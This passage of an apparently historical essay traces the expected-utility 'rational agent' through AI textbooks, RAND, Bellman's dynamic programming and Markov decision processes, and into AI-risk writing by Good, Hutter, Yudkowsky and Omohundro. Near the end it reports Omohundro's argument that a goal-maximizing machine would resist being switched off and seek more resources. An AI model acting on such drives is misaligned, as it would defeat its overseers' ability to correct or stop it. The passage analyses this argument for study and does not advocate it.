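They criticized the fixed, fully known objective but kept the principle of maximum expected utility. The fourth edition's chapter on simple decisions includes a section on unknown preferences, and a small example shows how an agent might treat its objective as uncertain. Suppose a taxi can take a fast, winding road or a slow, smooth one. The fast road is worth 10 to a passenger in a hurry and 2 to one who gets carsick, and the smooth road is worth 4 and 8. If the taxi thinks both kinds of passenger are equally likely, either road has an expected utility of 6. Asking the passenger reduces utility by 1 but lets the taxi pick the right road, for an expected utility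 of (10 + 8)/2 − 1 = 8. A taxi with a fixed objective of speed would have no reason to ask. The taxi that asks still maximizes expected utility, but it takes the expectation over the passenger's possible preferences as well as the state of the roads.

Russell also teaches students to question the principle of maximizing expected utility. In *Rational Decisions*, lecture slides for a Berkeley course, Russell and Song state the principle and then ask where utilities come from, whether averaging them makes sense, and what to do if people's preferences can't be described by utilities.

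### Did the book cause the turn to rational agents?

By their own account, Russell and Norvig were organizing ideas that other researchers had already put forward. In their historical notes, they credited Doyle with proposing in 1983 that designing rational agents was the core of AI, and Horvitz and his colleagues with suggesting in 1988 that the field take maximum expected utility as its basis. They also traced the idea of rational action partly to economics.

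In *A review of Russell and Norvig's new AI text*, Subramanian (1994) wrote that people had often defined AI around the dream of intelligent agents, but that Russell and Norvig's book was the first attempt to present the field's technical achievements to a broad scientific audience in those terms. Subramanian was also Russell's co-author on bounded optimality, so she was not a neutral judge. Genesereth and Nilsson's 1987 textbook had ended with a chapter on agents but was not organized around them.

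Two rival textbooks from 1998 took a similar approach. Nilsson's *Artificial Intelligence: A New Synthesis* used agents as its "central characters", according to the publisher's description, starting with agents that only react and gradually giving them more abilities. David Poole, Alan Mackworth and Randy Goebel defined their subject as the design of intelligent agents. In *Making Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1998), lecture slides for their textbook, they explained that what an agent should do depends on its abilities, beliefs and preferences, and that decision theory specifies how to trade off the desirability of outcomes against their probabilities. Russell and Norvig quote both textbooks in their second edition as examples of the "acting rationally" approach.

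Russell and Norvig may have influenced their rivals, or they may all have been responding to the same research. The dates fit both explanations. The second is particularly plausible for Nilsson, who had written about agents eleven years earlier.

Russell and Norvig's textbook was widely used, by their own count. In the preface to the second edition, they reported that more than 600 universities and colleges had adopted the first, and by the third edition they counted over 1,000 schools that had used the book. These figures don't show how much of the agent framework teachers passed on.

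Pollack, who reviewed the book after teaching from preprints for two years, thought it was terrific, but for reasons that had little to do with agents. She gave the agent theme "little air time" in her lectures because the connection to agents seemed forced for game playing, somewhat irrelevant for much of search and too obvious to dwell on elsewhere. She told readers who considered agents the latest buzzword that they could skip the agent material and still get a first-rate education in AI.

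The order of topics also affected what students learned. Pollack and her colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh taught roughly the first half of the book, on search, logic and planning, in one semester and most of the rest in the next. A student who took only the first course would have read that a rational agent maximizes its expected score, then spent the semester on methods that mostly reach goals without weighing probabilities.

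Recent courses show a similar mixture. In the introduction to *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Basel course, Helmert (2026) includes a chapter on rational agents and quotes Russell and Norvig's 1995 edition on how the field had matured. But Helmert also tells students that many paradigms coexist in AI and that AI borrows methods from logic, statistics and decision theory. A University of Edinburgh course still assigns an extract from the textbook's third edition that explains how to describe actions, such as flying a plane between two airports, by the conditions that must hold beforehand and their definite effects, with no probabilities.

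On this evidence, the book recorded a change already under way in research and probably did much to spread it through teaching. It is much less clear that the book persuaded AI researchers to build programs that maximize expected utility.

### Did the rational-agent approach prevail throughout AI's history?

The fourth edition makes the stronger historical claim that the rational-agent approach has prevailed throughout most of the field's history, according to the notes in *What is AI?*. In the early decades, rational agents used logic and made definite plans to reach specific goals. Later ones used probability and machine learning to seek the best expected outcome.

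If "rational agent" means one that maximizes expected utility, the claim is false for roughly the first three decades of AI. *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, from a later textbook by Poole and Mackworth, describes early planning as assuming that actions were deterministic, and reports that AI researchers avoided probabilities until Bayesian networks made them practical. Tools for maximizing expected utility were available much earlier, since Richard Bellman published his work on Markov decision processes in 1957, but AI researchers developed them into decision-theoretic planning only in the 1990s. Before then, only a few people had used utilities, such as Feldman and Sproull in their monkey problem.

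The claim that the rational-agent approach "prevailed" is easier to defend if logical rationality counts too. McCarthy's advice taker and Newell's knowledge level both fit the description of agents making definite plans to reach goals. Even then, "prevailed" is too strong. Russell and Norvig wrote in the third edition that all four approaches in their table had been followed, "each by different people with different methods". Newell and Simon wanted GPS to reason as people do, and many builders of expert systems wanted to capture what specialists knew.

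Russell and Norvig dated the change differently in their second edition. Its history chapter has a section called "The emergence of intelligent agents (1995–present)", which starts in the year their first edition came out. The notes on the fourth edition list eight periods of AI history, and none is about the emergence of agents.

On a still broader reading, a rational agent is anything that does the right thing by some objective. That would make the claim almost impossible to refute. The square-root key, the clock and the Logic Theorist, whose objective was to find a proof, would all qualify. Simon could have accepted the claim in that sense without retracting anything he had written about satisficing.

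## How much of this decision theory came from RAND?

RAND's staff and visitors developed the mathematics of repeated choice, one major part of the decision theory that AI later adopted. The axioms of expected utility, the idea of probability as degree of belief and the practice of decision analysis mostly began elsewhere. Newell and Shaw also wrote heuristic programs at RAND, and Simon drafted his model of satisficing for RAND, so it contributed to the early development of both satisficing and maximizing.

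### Heuristic programs at RAND

RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit corporation in 1948. Its mathematicians, economists, engineers and social scientists worked in Santa Monica, California, mainly for the Air Force.

Newell and Shaw were RAND employees, and one of their early joint tasks was to print simulated radar maps. Simon was a RAND consultant who taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Newell moved there in 1955 to work with him but stayed on RAND's payroll. *Artificial Intelligence: A Rand Perspective* (Klahr and Waterman, 1986) traced RAND's leading place in AI to the three men's programs.

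According to RAND's *Willis Ware, Computer Pioneer, Helped Build Early Machines and Warned About Security*, the JOHNNIAC computer, which ran the Logic Theorist, was a copy of a machine that von Neumann's team had designed, and RAND named it after him. Von Neumann, who also consulted for RAND, was a founder of expected utility theory, but the Logic Theorist used no utilities or probabilities. Henrion and colleagues call him a common progenitor of AI and decision theory. That is a loose connection between the two fields, though, because his work on computers made every later kind of program possible.

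### Bellman's gold mines

Richard Bellman was a Stanford mathematician interested in number theory when he spent the summer of 1949 consulting for RAND. *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (Dreyfus, 2002) collects passages from his autobiography about the next few years. Bellman asked a colleague, Ed Paxson, what RAND was interested in, and Paxson suggested decisions made in several stages. Bellman eventually gave up a tenured post to work on them. *Richard Bellman at RAND*, a page from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, dates his time on the staff from 1953 to 1965.

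Bellman called his method dynamic programming. In his autobiography, he said he chose the name in the fall of 1950 to hide his mathematical work from Charles Wilson, a secretary of defense who hated the word "research". But Wilson didn't take office until January 1953, and Bellman had already published a paper with "dynamic programming" in its title in 1952, so the story can't be right as he told it. That is a reason for caution about his other recollections.

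*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) gives the example of an owner with two gold mines and one machine. Each day the owner chooses a mine, and the machine either extracts a fixed share of that mine's gold or breaks beyond repair.

Suppose both mines hold 100 units of gold. In the first, the machine has a 0.9 probability of surviving and extracting 20% of the gold, for an expected yield of 18. In the second, it has a 0.6 probability of surviving and extracting 50%, for an expected yield of 30. The second mine is better for a single day, but over two days, using the first mine and then the second yields 18 + 0.9 × 30 = 45 on average, while the reverse order yields 30 + 0.6 × 18 = 40.8. Bellman's rule is to divide each mine's expected yield by the chance of losing the machine there and choose the mine with the higher result, which is the first, since 18/0.1 = 180 and 30/0.4 =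 75. Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro, who were both at RAND in the summer of 1951, found that this rule fails in more complicated problems.

Bellman recalled that the gold-mining equation came from "multi-strike analysis". The machine was presumably a stand-in for a bomber that might not return.

His general method rests on what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision is, the later decisions must be the best ones for the state it leads to. A planner can therefore start with the last decision and work backward. With 10 possible states, 5 actions and 20 stages, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences of actions. Working backward, the planner compares 5 actions in each of 10 states at each of 20 stages, for a total of 1,000 evaluations.

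Bellman wrote that listing every sequence was impractical and blamed "a demand for too much information". The remark resembles Simon's views, but Bellman reduced the computation needed to find the best answer, while Simon gave up looking for it. Bellman's planner still needs to know the probabilities.

### Others who worked on the same problem

Bellman wasn't the first to work backward through uncertain decisions. In 1940 the French engineer Pierre Massé formulated a similar method for managing reservoirs, which he published in 1944. Bellman cited a 1949 paper on sequential decisions by Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick, and a 1951 paper on inventories by Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak. The Cowles Commission, an economics research group then at the University of Chicago, issued the inventory paper, but Harris worked with Bellman at RAND in the summer of 1951, so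 the paper wasn't purely a Chicago product.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) traces Markov decision processes to inventory problems of the late 1940s and 1950s, and describes Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on games as a two-player version. Most of the research nevertheless took place at RAND. In *An Introduction to Dynamic Programming*, Gluss (1961) described the field as the work of a small group of mathematicians, most of them on RAND's staff.

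### Markov decision processes

In *A Markovian Decision Process* (April 1957), Bellman considered a factory machine that may break down or produce defective items. At each stage the owner can keep producing, inspect the machine or replace parts, and the best choice depends on how many items the machine has made since its last inspection.

This is a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities and rewards. It consists of:

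- a set of states s
- a set of actions a
- the probability P(s′ given s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If something about the past matters, such as the time since the last inspection in this example, the modeler has to include it in the state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

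For a process with no fixed end, the usual aim is to maximize expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. The value V(s) of a state is what the agent can expect from there if it always acts optimally, and it satisfies Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ given s, a) × V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The bracket is the expected utility of taking an action now and acting optimally afterward. The equation therefore extends expected utility from a single choice to a lifetime of choices, provided that the utility of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards. That is a real restriction. An owner who cares about avoiding two bad days in a row can't express this as a sum of daily rewards without adding yesterday's result to the state.

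In his 1957 paper, Bellman studied what happens to total undiscounted reward as the number of stages grows. He proved that under certain conditions the best average reward per stage is the same from every starting state.

### From Howard to AI planning

Ronald Howard, who later worked on influence diagrams, wrote his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Studies in discrete dynamic programming* (Howard, 1958). In a 1960 book he presented policy iteration, which improves a policy directly:

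1. Start with any policy.
2. Calculate the value of every state under that policy.
3. In each state, check whether a different first action, followed by the old policy, would do better. If so, change the policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Suppose a machine is either sound or worn. Running a sound machine earns 10 a day, with a 20% chance that it is worn the next day. Running a worn machine earns 4, and it stays worn. A repair costs 10 and takes a day, after which the machine is sound. The discount factor is 0.9.

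| Policy | Value when sound | Value when worn |
|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 61.4 | 40.0 |
| Repair when worn | 69.5 | 52.5 |

The algorithm starts with the policy "never repair". If the owner of a worn machine repaired it today and then followed that policy, the result would be worth −10 + 0.9 × 61.4 = 45.3. This is more than the 40 from never repairing it, so the policy changes to repairing worn machines. Under the new policy, running a worn machine for one more day before repairing it would be worth 4 + 0.9 × 52.5 = 51.3, which is less than the 52.5 from repairing it now. Repairing a sound machine would be an even worse change, so the algorithm stops with the best policy.

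Bellman had recommended improving policies by successive approximation in 1954. It is unclear how much Howard took from him. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats Bellman's equation, Howard's algorithm and later theorems by Blackwell as one framework for planning. Reinforcement learning uses the same framework without assuming that the agent knows the probabilities and rewards, so the agent has to learn from experience how to act.

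AI planning researchers were slow to adopt these models. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) blamed two obstacles in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey first published in 1999. The models came from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organizations efficiently, and nobody had explained clearly how they related to AI planning. AI researchers also doubted that the methods could handle large problems. For example, a robot's world with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states. Operations research specialists often simplified problems by hand first, but AI researchers wanted programs that could solve problems posed by people without that skill.

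Thomas Dean, who worked on "anytime" algorithms, and Stuart Russell were among the researchers who adopted the framework in the early 1990s. The 1995 paper *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) already called these models the theoretical foundation of both decision-theoretic planning and reinforcement learning.

Boutilier and colleagues used the example of an office robot to show the difference from older planning. The robot earns 3 for every step on which nobody is waiting for coffee and 1 for every step on which no mail is waiting. Fetching coffee or mail takes one step. Delivering mail always works, but each attempt to deliver coffee works only 30% of the time. With two steps left, the robot should fetch the mail, because delivering it is worth 1 and trying to deliver coffee is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. With three steps left, it should fetch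 the coffee, because it has time for two delivery attempts, which are worth 2.43 compared with 2 for the mail.

Traditional planners treated any plan that reached the goal as equally good, and the survey describes their solutions as "satisficing". It also cites a 1995 method by Nicholas Kushmerick, Hanks and Daniel Weld that accepts any plan whose chance of success exceeds a preset threshold. With a threshold of 50%, this method would accept the three-step coffee plan, which succeeds 51% of the time. So AI researchers were still developing satisficing planners, now with probabilities, the year Russell and Norvig's textbook came out.

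### Decision theory from elsewhere

Bellman's equation takes probabilities and utilities as given. The theory of how to derive them is older than RAND. Frank Ramsey, a philosopher at Cambridge, showed in 1926 how to derive a person's degrees of belief and utilities from their choices among bets. In Italy in the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti argued that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, because someone whose beliefs violate them can accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. For example, someone who assigns a probability of 0.6 to both rain and no rain would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.20 and pay $1 in total whether or not it rains, so the buyer always loses 20 cents.

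Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote their axioms at Princeton, before von Neumann advised RAND. Leonard Savage combined utility with Ramsey and de Finetti's subjective probability in 1954, while he was a professor at the University of Chicago. I. J. Good learned to weigh evidence as a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park. He and Alan Turing added the logarithms of likelihood ratios, so two independent clues that each multiplied the odds by 10 counted as one unit each and together multiplied the odds by 100.

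Decision analysis developed in universities and consulting firms in the 1960s. At Harvard, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer taught managers to draw a tree of choices and chance events and work back from the outcomes, using the same arithmetic as dynamic programming. Ronald Howard moved from MIT to Stanford and built up a similar practice there. By 1991, according to Henrion and colleagues, there were about as many professional decision analysts as builders of expert systems.

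This work entered AI mainly through medicine. Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted applied Bayesian and decision-analytic ideas to diagnosis in 1959, and early diagnostic programs followed in the 1960s. In the 1980s Horvitz and Heckerman, doctoral students at Stanford, used Howard's micromorts to measure Pathfinder's mistakes. Howard's work therefore reached AI through both decision analysis and Markov decision processes, which Bellman had developed at RAND.

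| Idea | Main people and places | Link to RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as degree of belief | Ramsey, Cambridge, 1926; de Finetti, Italy, 1930s | None; RAND didn't exist yet |
| Axioms of expected utility | Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Princeton, 1944–47 | Von Neumann later consulted there |
| Dynamic programming | Bellman, from 1949 | Developed mostly by RAND staff and visitors |
| Satisficing | Simon, 1953–55 | First draft written as a consultant |
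| Heuristic search | Newell, Shaw and Simon, from 1955 | Two employees, one consultant and RAND's computer |
| Policy iteration | Howard, MIT, 1958–60 | Built on the kind of problem Bellman studied |
| Decision analysis | Raiffa, Harvard, and Howard, Stanford, 1960s | Indirect, through shared mathematics |

### Historians on Cold War rationality

Some historians give RAND a much larger role. *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), by Paul Erickson and five co-authors, describes how scholars in many fields came to treat rationality after the Second World War as following definite rules that a machine could carry out. Amadae (2018) draws on this work in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* to argue that military needs drove the development of game theory, operations research and even bounded rationality. She thinks economists would probably not have accepted rational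 choice theory without the military's early support for game theory. On her account, these methods removed the need for a conscious person who understands the problem, so they could apply to both people and computers.

This fits RAND's record of paying for both kinds of research. But "following rules that a machine could carry out" describes every computer program, including the Logic Theorist, so it can't explain why AI moved from satisficing toward maximizing. Amadae concentrates on game theory and nuclear strategy, while the textbook rational agent relies mostly on the theory of how a single agent decides under uncertainty. She reports that RAND's staff had grown disenchanted with game theory by the 1960s. Her claim about military support may be right about economists, but it doesn't account for the work of Ramsey, de Finetti or Massé.

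*A Tale of Two Rationalities* (Foka-Kavalieraki, 2025) separates two traditions that critics of rational choice often confuse. The axiomatic tradition, based at Princeton, RAND and the Cowles Commission, was mathematical, government-funded and meant to help officials plan. The other, Milton Friedman and Gary Becker's Chicago school of economics, studied how people respond to prices and incentives, and judged theories by their predictions. In 1963 the Chicago economist Ronald Coase wrote a report for RAND that recommended auctioning radio frequencies, and RAND suppressed it.

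Foka-Kavalieraki places Simon in the axiomatic tradition, although he criticized it, because he worked in the same government-funded circles. By this classification too, satisficing and maximizing have a common origin.

She goes too far when she writes that there was "no connection between the two traditions". She reports that Friedman attended Cowles seminars, and her bibliography lists a 1952 article on expected utility that he wrote with Savage. The Coase episode shows a conflict over markets and planning, not over whether rational agents maximize. Her distinction is still useful for AI, because the axioms and algorithms that AI researchers borrowed came mostly from the tradition she calls axiomatic.

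### What a shared employer can explain

Where people worked helps explain which problems they took up and whom they met. Without Paxson's suggestion and RAND's money, Bellman might have stayed with number theory. The Air Force's interests also help explain why he studied missions in which a machine might not survive.

Massé's reservoirs and Bellman's bombers call for the same kind of backward calculation, so RAND's involvement doesn't make the mathematics military in content. RAND also didn't direct everything that carried its name. Bellman's 1957 paper on Markov decision processes belongs to a series that, according to RAND, authors usually prepared on their own time.

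A shared employer also can't show what later readers borrowed. A student in the 1990s could learn Bellman's equation from an operations research textbook without knowing anything about RAND. To find out where writers on AI risk got their model, we have to look at what they read and cited.

Bellman doubted that his method could settle the largest questions. In his autobiography, he wrote that mathematics and computers couldn't yet handle the important problems of society because people didn't understand the consequences of their decisions and "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise".

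## Where did writers on AI risk get the maximizing agent?

Writers on AI risk got the maximizing agent from several places. The best documented is the decision theory of the 1940s and 1950s. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied it to advanced AI in 2007 and 2008, and named von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage as his sources. Writers on AI risk also took some of their vocabulary from AI textbooks, but less of their argument that an advanced machine would become a maximizer.

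### Four routes and how to tell them apart

A writer could have come to the maximizing agent in at least four ways:

- From AI textbooks, chiefly Russell and Norvig's. The best evidence would be a citation to the book for the definition of a rational agent, or a distinctive term such as "performance measure".
- From von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage directly. Anyone can cite a famous book, so the best evidence would be a writer who works with the axioms.
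- From I. J. Good, or from Marcus Hutter's mathematical theory of agents. Both men are also known for other ideas, so a writer would have to use them for maximization in particular.
- From economics or the psychology of bias. Signs of this would be talk of "economic agents", or examples from experiments in which people's choices violate the theory.

Dates can only rule sources out. Russell and Norvig's textbook came out about twelve years before Omohundro's talks, so he could have learned the model there, but the dates don't show that he did. Writers' own accounts of where they got the idea are better evidence, although people sometimes cite the most respected source for an idea instead of the one where they found it. Finding the same idea in two works is weak evidence that one took it from the other, because all four routes start from the same few theorems.

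A writer could also have taken the word "agent" from an AI textbook and the argument for maximizing expected utility from the axioms of utility theory.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good seems to link decision theory to AI risk, since he had written about maximizing expected utility by 1952. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

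Good's argument doesn't depend on the machine having a utility function, because a machine that designed its successors by heuristic search could start the same process if it designed them well enough. In his abstract, which doesn't mention utility, Good looks to the brain for guidance and proposes a "subassembly theory" of memory and meaning, based on Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons work together.

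Later writers cited Good for the idea of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues began *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with his 1965 proposal and described their institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion. At a 2007 conference on advanced AI, Omohundro repeated Good's prediction and then used von Neumann and Morgenstern's work to explain how a self-improving machine would choose (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007). Good gave these writers a reason to think about such machines, but this is not evidence that they learned about maximization from him.

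### Hutter's universal agent

Marcus Hutter's theory is probably the most exact description of a maximizing agent in this literature. He presented it in 2000 and expanded it in his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Decision theory specifies how an agent should choose if it knows the probabilities, but Hutter wanted an agent that could start without knowing them.

His agent, AIXI, considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI discards the programs that contradict its observations and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs.

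Suppose only two programs are left, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one has four times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. One action earns 5 under the first program and nothing under the second, for an expected reward of 4. Another earns 3 under the first and 10 under the second, for an expected reward of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, so AIXI takes the second action. No real computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider.

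Hutter took the principle of maximizing from decision theory and didn't set out to defend it. He also needed axioms about preferences less, because AIXI receives its reward as a number from outside, along with its other observations.

A citation to Hutter may concern work other than the maximizing agent. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) praised a 2002 result of Hutter's, an algorithm that solves large enough instances of any well-defined problem in at most about five times as long as the fastest algorithm takes. It spends most of its time running the best method found so far and the rest searching for a proof that another method is better. The result helped Omohundro explain how a program might improve itself, but it gives no reason for an agent to maximize expected utility.

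### Yudkowsky's early writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wrote *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. He divided an AI's motives into "supergoals", which it pursues for their own sake, and "subgoals", which it pursues because they lead to a supergoal.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) credited this work with an early warning that an AI may do great harm by following a simple instruction. In his own example, a company tells its AI to maximize profits. A human manager would balance this instruction against norms such as "do not steal", but the AI would steal whenever it calculated that it could avoid the legal consequences.

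In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote in terms of goals and subgoals, as the General Problem Solver and AI planning had, so his language was closer to that tradition than to economics. But by then the words were too common to show where he got them.

In 2008 Yudkowsky warned against programming an AI with means, such as a political system, instead of ends. He argued that an AI with sound methods of inference could correct its programmers' factual mistakes. Even programmers who believed that the Sun went around the Earth could build an AI that found out otherwise, if they knew the mathematics of Bayesian probability. They wouldn't need to know the mathematics of planetary motion. This argument separates an agent's beliefs from its goals, as decision theory does. But the AI textbooks and Pearl's work on Bayesian networks made the same separation, so we can't tell from this passage where Yudkowsky learned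 it.

### Omohundro's rational economic agent

Omohundro ran a company, Self-Aware Systems, that was working on software able to understand and rewrite itself, and he wanted to predict how such software would behave. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. It didn't matter to him whether the system was a neural network, a theorem prover or something else.

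Omohundro introduced utilities in his talk as a way to handle conflicting goals. If a machine's owner wants it to play both chess and checkers, it needs a way to weigh one against the other. He presented the utility function as a notion from economics, and he named von Neumann and Aumann but no AI textbook. Russell and Norvig's textbook had also given conflicting goals as a reason for utilities, but the point is simple enough that Omohundro could have made it independently.

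In the Stanford talk, Omohundro called his model the rational economic agent. It chooses the action that maximizes expected utility, observes what happens, and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Omohundro traced expected utility theory to von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) for choices with known probabilities, such as bets on a roulette wheel. For choices where people disagree about the odds, such as bets on a horse race, he cited Savage (1954) and a 1963 extension by Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann. He described much of AI as the search for efficient ways to do what this economic theory prescribes.

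Economics also gave him working methods, such as his "resource balance principle", which is that a system should divide a resource so that a little more of it would be equally useful everywhere. Suppose two programs share 40 megabytes of memory. The first takes 900/x seconds with x megabytes, and the second takes 100/y seconds with y megabytes. An equal split gives a total of 45 + 5 = 50 seconds. Giving the first program 30 megabytes and the second 10 reduces the total to 30 + 10 = 40 seconds, and a little more memory would then speed up both programs at the same rate. Simon had found the same rule in his economics books, and the playground managers in Milwaukee couldn't apply it.

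Omohundro applied the same reasoning to an agent's thinking about its own thinking. He said the agent would stop when acting had a higher expected utility than further thought. Horvitz, Russell and other AI researchers had already studied this problem, but Omohundro presented his answer as following directly from the economic model.

In the Summit talk, he said that every graduate economics text covers the theory, and he called its agent *Homo economicus*. He agreed with behavioral economists that this agent is a poor model of people, but he expected it to describe AI much better. Simon's experiments don't contradict that prediction, since they were about people, but his point about limited computing power applies to machines too.

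### A money pump in numbers

Omohundro thought it would be hard to argue that a machine with a complicated history must obey a particular list of axioms. He therefore argued that a machine that violated them would have "vulnerabilities," his word for anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards.

His simplest example is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Suppose the agent starts in Palo Alto with $600 and would pay up to $30 for each move, and each drive costs $20.

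| Drive | Money left |
|---|---|
| Palo Alto to San Francisco | $580 |
| San Francisco to Berkeley | $560 |
| Berkeley to Palo Alto | $540 |

Each drive looks worthwhile when the agent sets out, but after one round the agent is back where it started and has lost $60. After ten rounds, it is still in Palo Alto and has no money.

No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign San Francisco a higher number than Palo Alto, Berkeley a higher number than San Francisco, and Palo Alto a higher number than Berkeley. Palo Alto would then need a higher number than itself. An agent that ranked the cities consistently, with Berkeley at the top, would drive to Berkeley and stay there.

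Omohundro also described a bird that attacked its reflection in his family's shiny car bumper for hours every day for a month. Evolution would remove this behavior if birds often met such bumpers, but it removes only mistakes that actually reduce the number of offspring animals have. A self-improving machine could look for mistakes it had not yet made and fix them in advance. Other agents would add to the pressure to do so, because they could profit from its inconsistencies by offering it bets it was sure to lose. Omohundro concluded that self-improvement would push very different systems toward the same design, the rational economic agent. The abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) attributes this design to von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

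He used this to derive the "drives" that made his work well known. A machine that maximizes the number of chess games it wins would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while off. It would also try to get more computing power, energy and materials if these could help it win.

The loop is a good argument against circular preferences, but it doesn't show that every agent should get rid of them. An agent that remembered its last trip around the loop could refuse a second, losing only $60 and keeping its preferences. Removing every inconsistency might also cost more than it saved. If checking for loops costs $1,000 and the agent expects to lose only $60 without the check, it should leave its preferences alone. Omohundro allowed for this in the 2008 talk, where he said the machine would remove its irrationalities if doing so was not too expensive.

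### What the theorems prove

Omohundro's argument doesn't exactly match his sources. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem are about how to represent preferences that obey the axioms, not about exploitation. The claim that an agent will lose resources if it violates the axioms needs a separate argument.

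In the 2008 talk, Omohundro conflated the axiomatic theorem with the exploitation argument, describing the "expected utility theorem" as showing that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is open to exploitation. *AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis of his forecast, describes the theorem the same way and identifies it as the basis of his assumption that AIs will express their goals as utility functions. Omohundro had been more careful at the Summit, where he explained that the original arguments were axiomatic and that he had reformulated them.

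Omohundro therefore took the mathematical model from the decision theory of the 1940s to 1960s. The argument from losses has other sources, including de Finetti's work on bets that are sure to lose. Omohundro's own contribution was to apply this argument to machines that can inspect and rewrite themselves.

### Yudkowsky's case for expected utility

Yudkowsky later defended the same conclusion at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, published on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI. He starts by asking why anyone should use expected utility. He notes that it is academically popular and "appears in all the textbooks", then asks why an AI would care about that. So he knew the theory was in textbooks, but he rejected their authority as a reason to believe it.

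His reason is that an agent that can't be described as maximizing expected utility must be following a "dominated strategy", meaning that another strategy would do strictly better by the agent's own standards. His example is a money pump with pizza toppings, and he credits Omohundro with a version about cities, so he got at least part of the argument through Omohundro, or Omohundro reinforced it.

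Some of his other examples are from psychology. In an experiment published in 2000, subjects read about a hospital administrator who must decide whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old. Most subjects were angry that he even considered refusing. Yudkowsky adds other ways to spend the money, such as a dialysis machine that costs $100,000 and saves three lives. An administrator who bought the transplant and rejected the machine could save more lives with the same budget. If he wants to save as many lives as possible, his choices must fit some consistent price per life, even if he would be horrified to name one.

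Another example is the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that people often make inconsistently:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Most people take A in the first choice and B in the second. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first answer implies that U($1 million) is greater than 0.9 × U($5 million). The second implies that 0.5 × U($1 million) is less than 0.45 × U($5 million), so U($1 million) is less than 0.9 × U($5 million), which contradicts the first.

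Yudkowsky shows how this can cost a person money. A switch is set to A, and a coin toss will decide whether she gets nothing or plays whichever option of the first choice the switch shows. Before the toss, she faces the second choice, in which she prefers B, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If she wins the toss, she faces the first choice, in which she prefers A, so she pays another penny to move it back and ends up two pennies poorer than if she had left the switch alone.

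The loss depends on her not looking ahead. If she foresees that she will switch back, she can keep the first penny. She could also decide on B at the start and stick to it. Either way, she avoids the loss without changing how she feels about the gambles. The example is therefore weaker than the loop of cities, where the agent's preferences are circular even at a single moment.

Gaps in preferences are even harder to exploit. Suppose a job-seeker has no view on whether a job in a sunny town is better than one in a big city, and a $1,000 bonus for the sunny job doesn't change that. She might trade the sunny job and its bonus for the city job, then trade that for the sunny job without the bonus, losing $1,000. She can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up. Her preferences are still incomplete, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but she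 doesn't lose anything.

Yudkowsky calls his demonstrations intuitive arguments that such theorems ought to exist, and says he knows less than 5% of the variants. For the full case, he refers readers to Cox's theorem about probability and Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. He says he can't reduce Wald's theorem to a simple demonstration, but he summarizes it as showing that any decision rule either amounts to Bayesian updating from some prior or performs strictly worse than one that does. His conclusion is about how an advanced AI would look to people, whatever calculations it performs internally.

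### Bostrom, Hibbard and Russell

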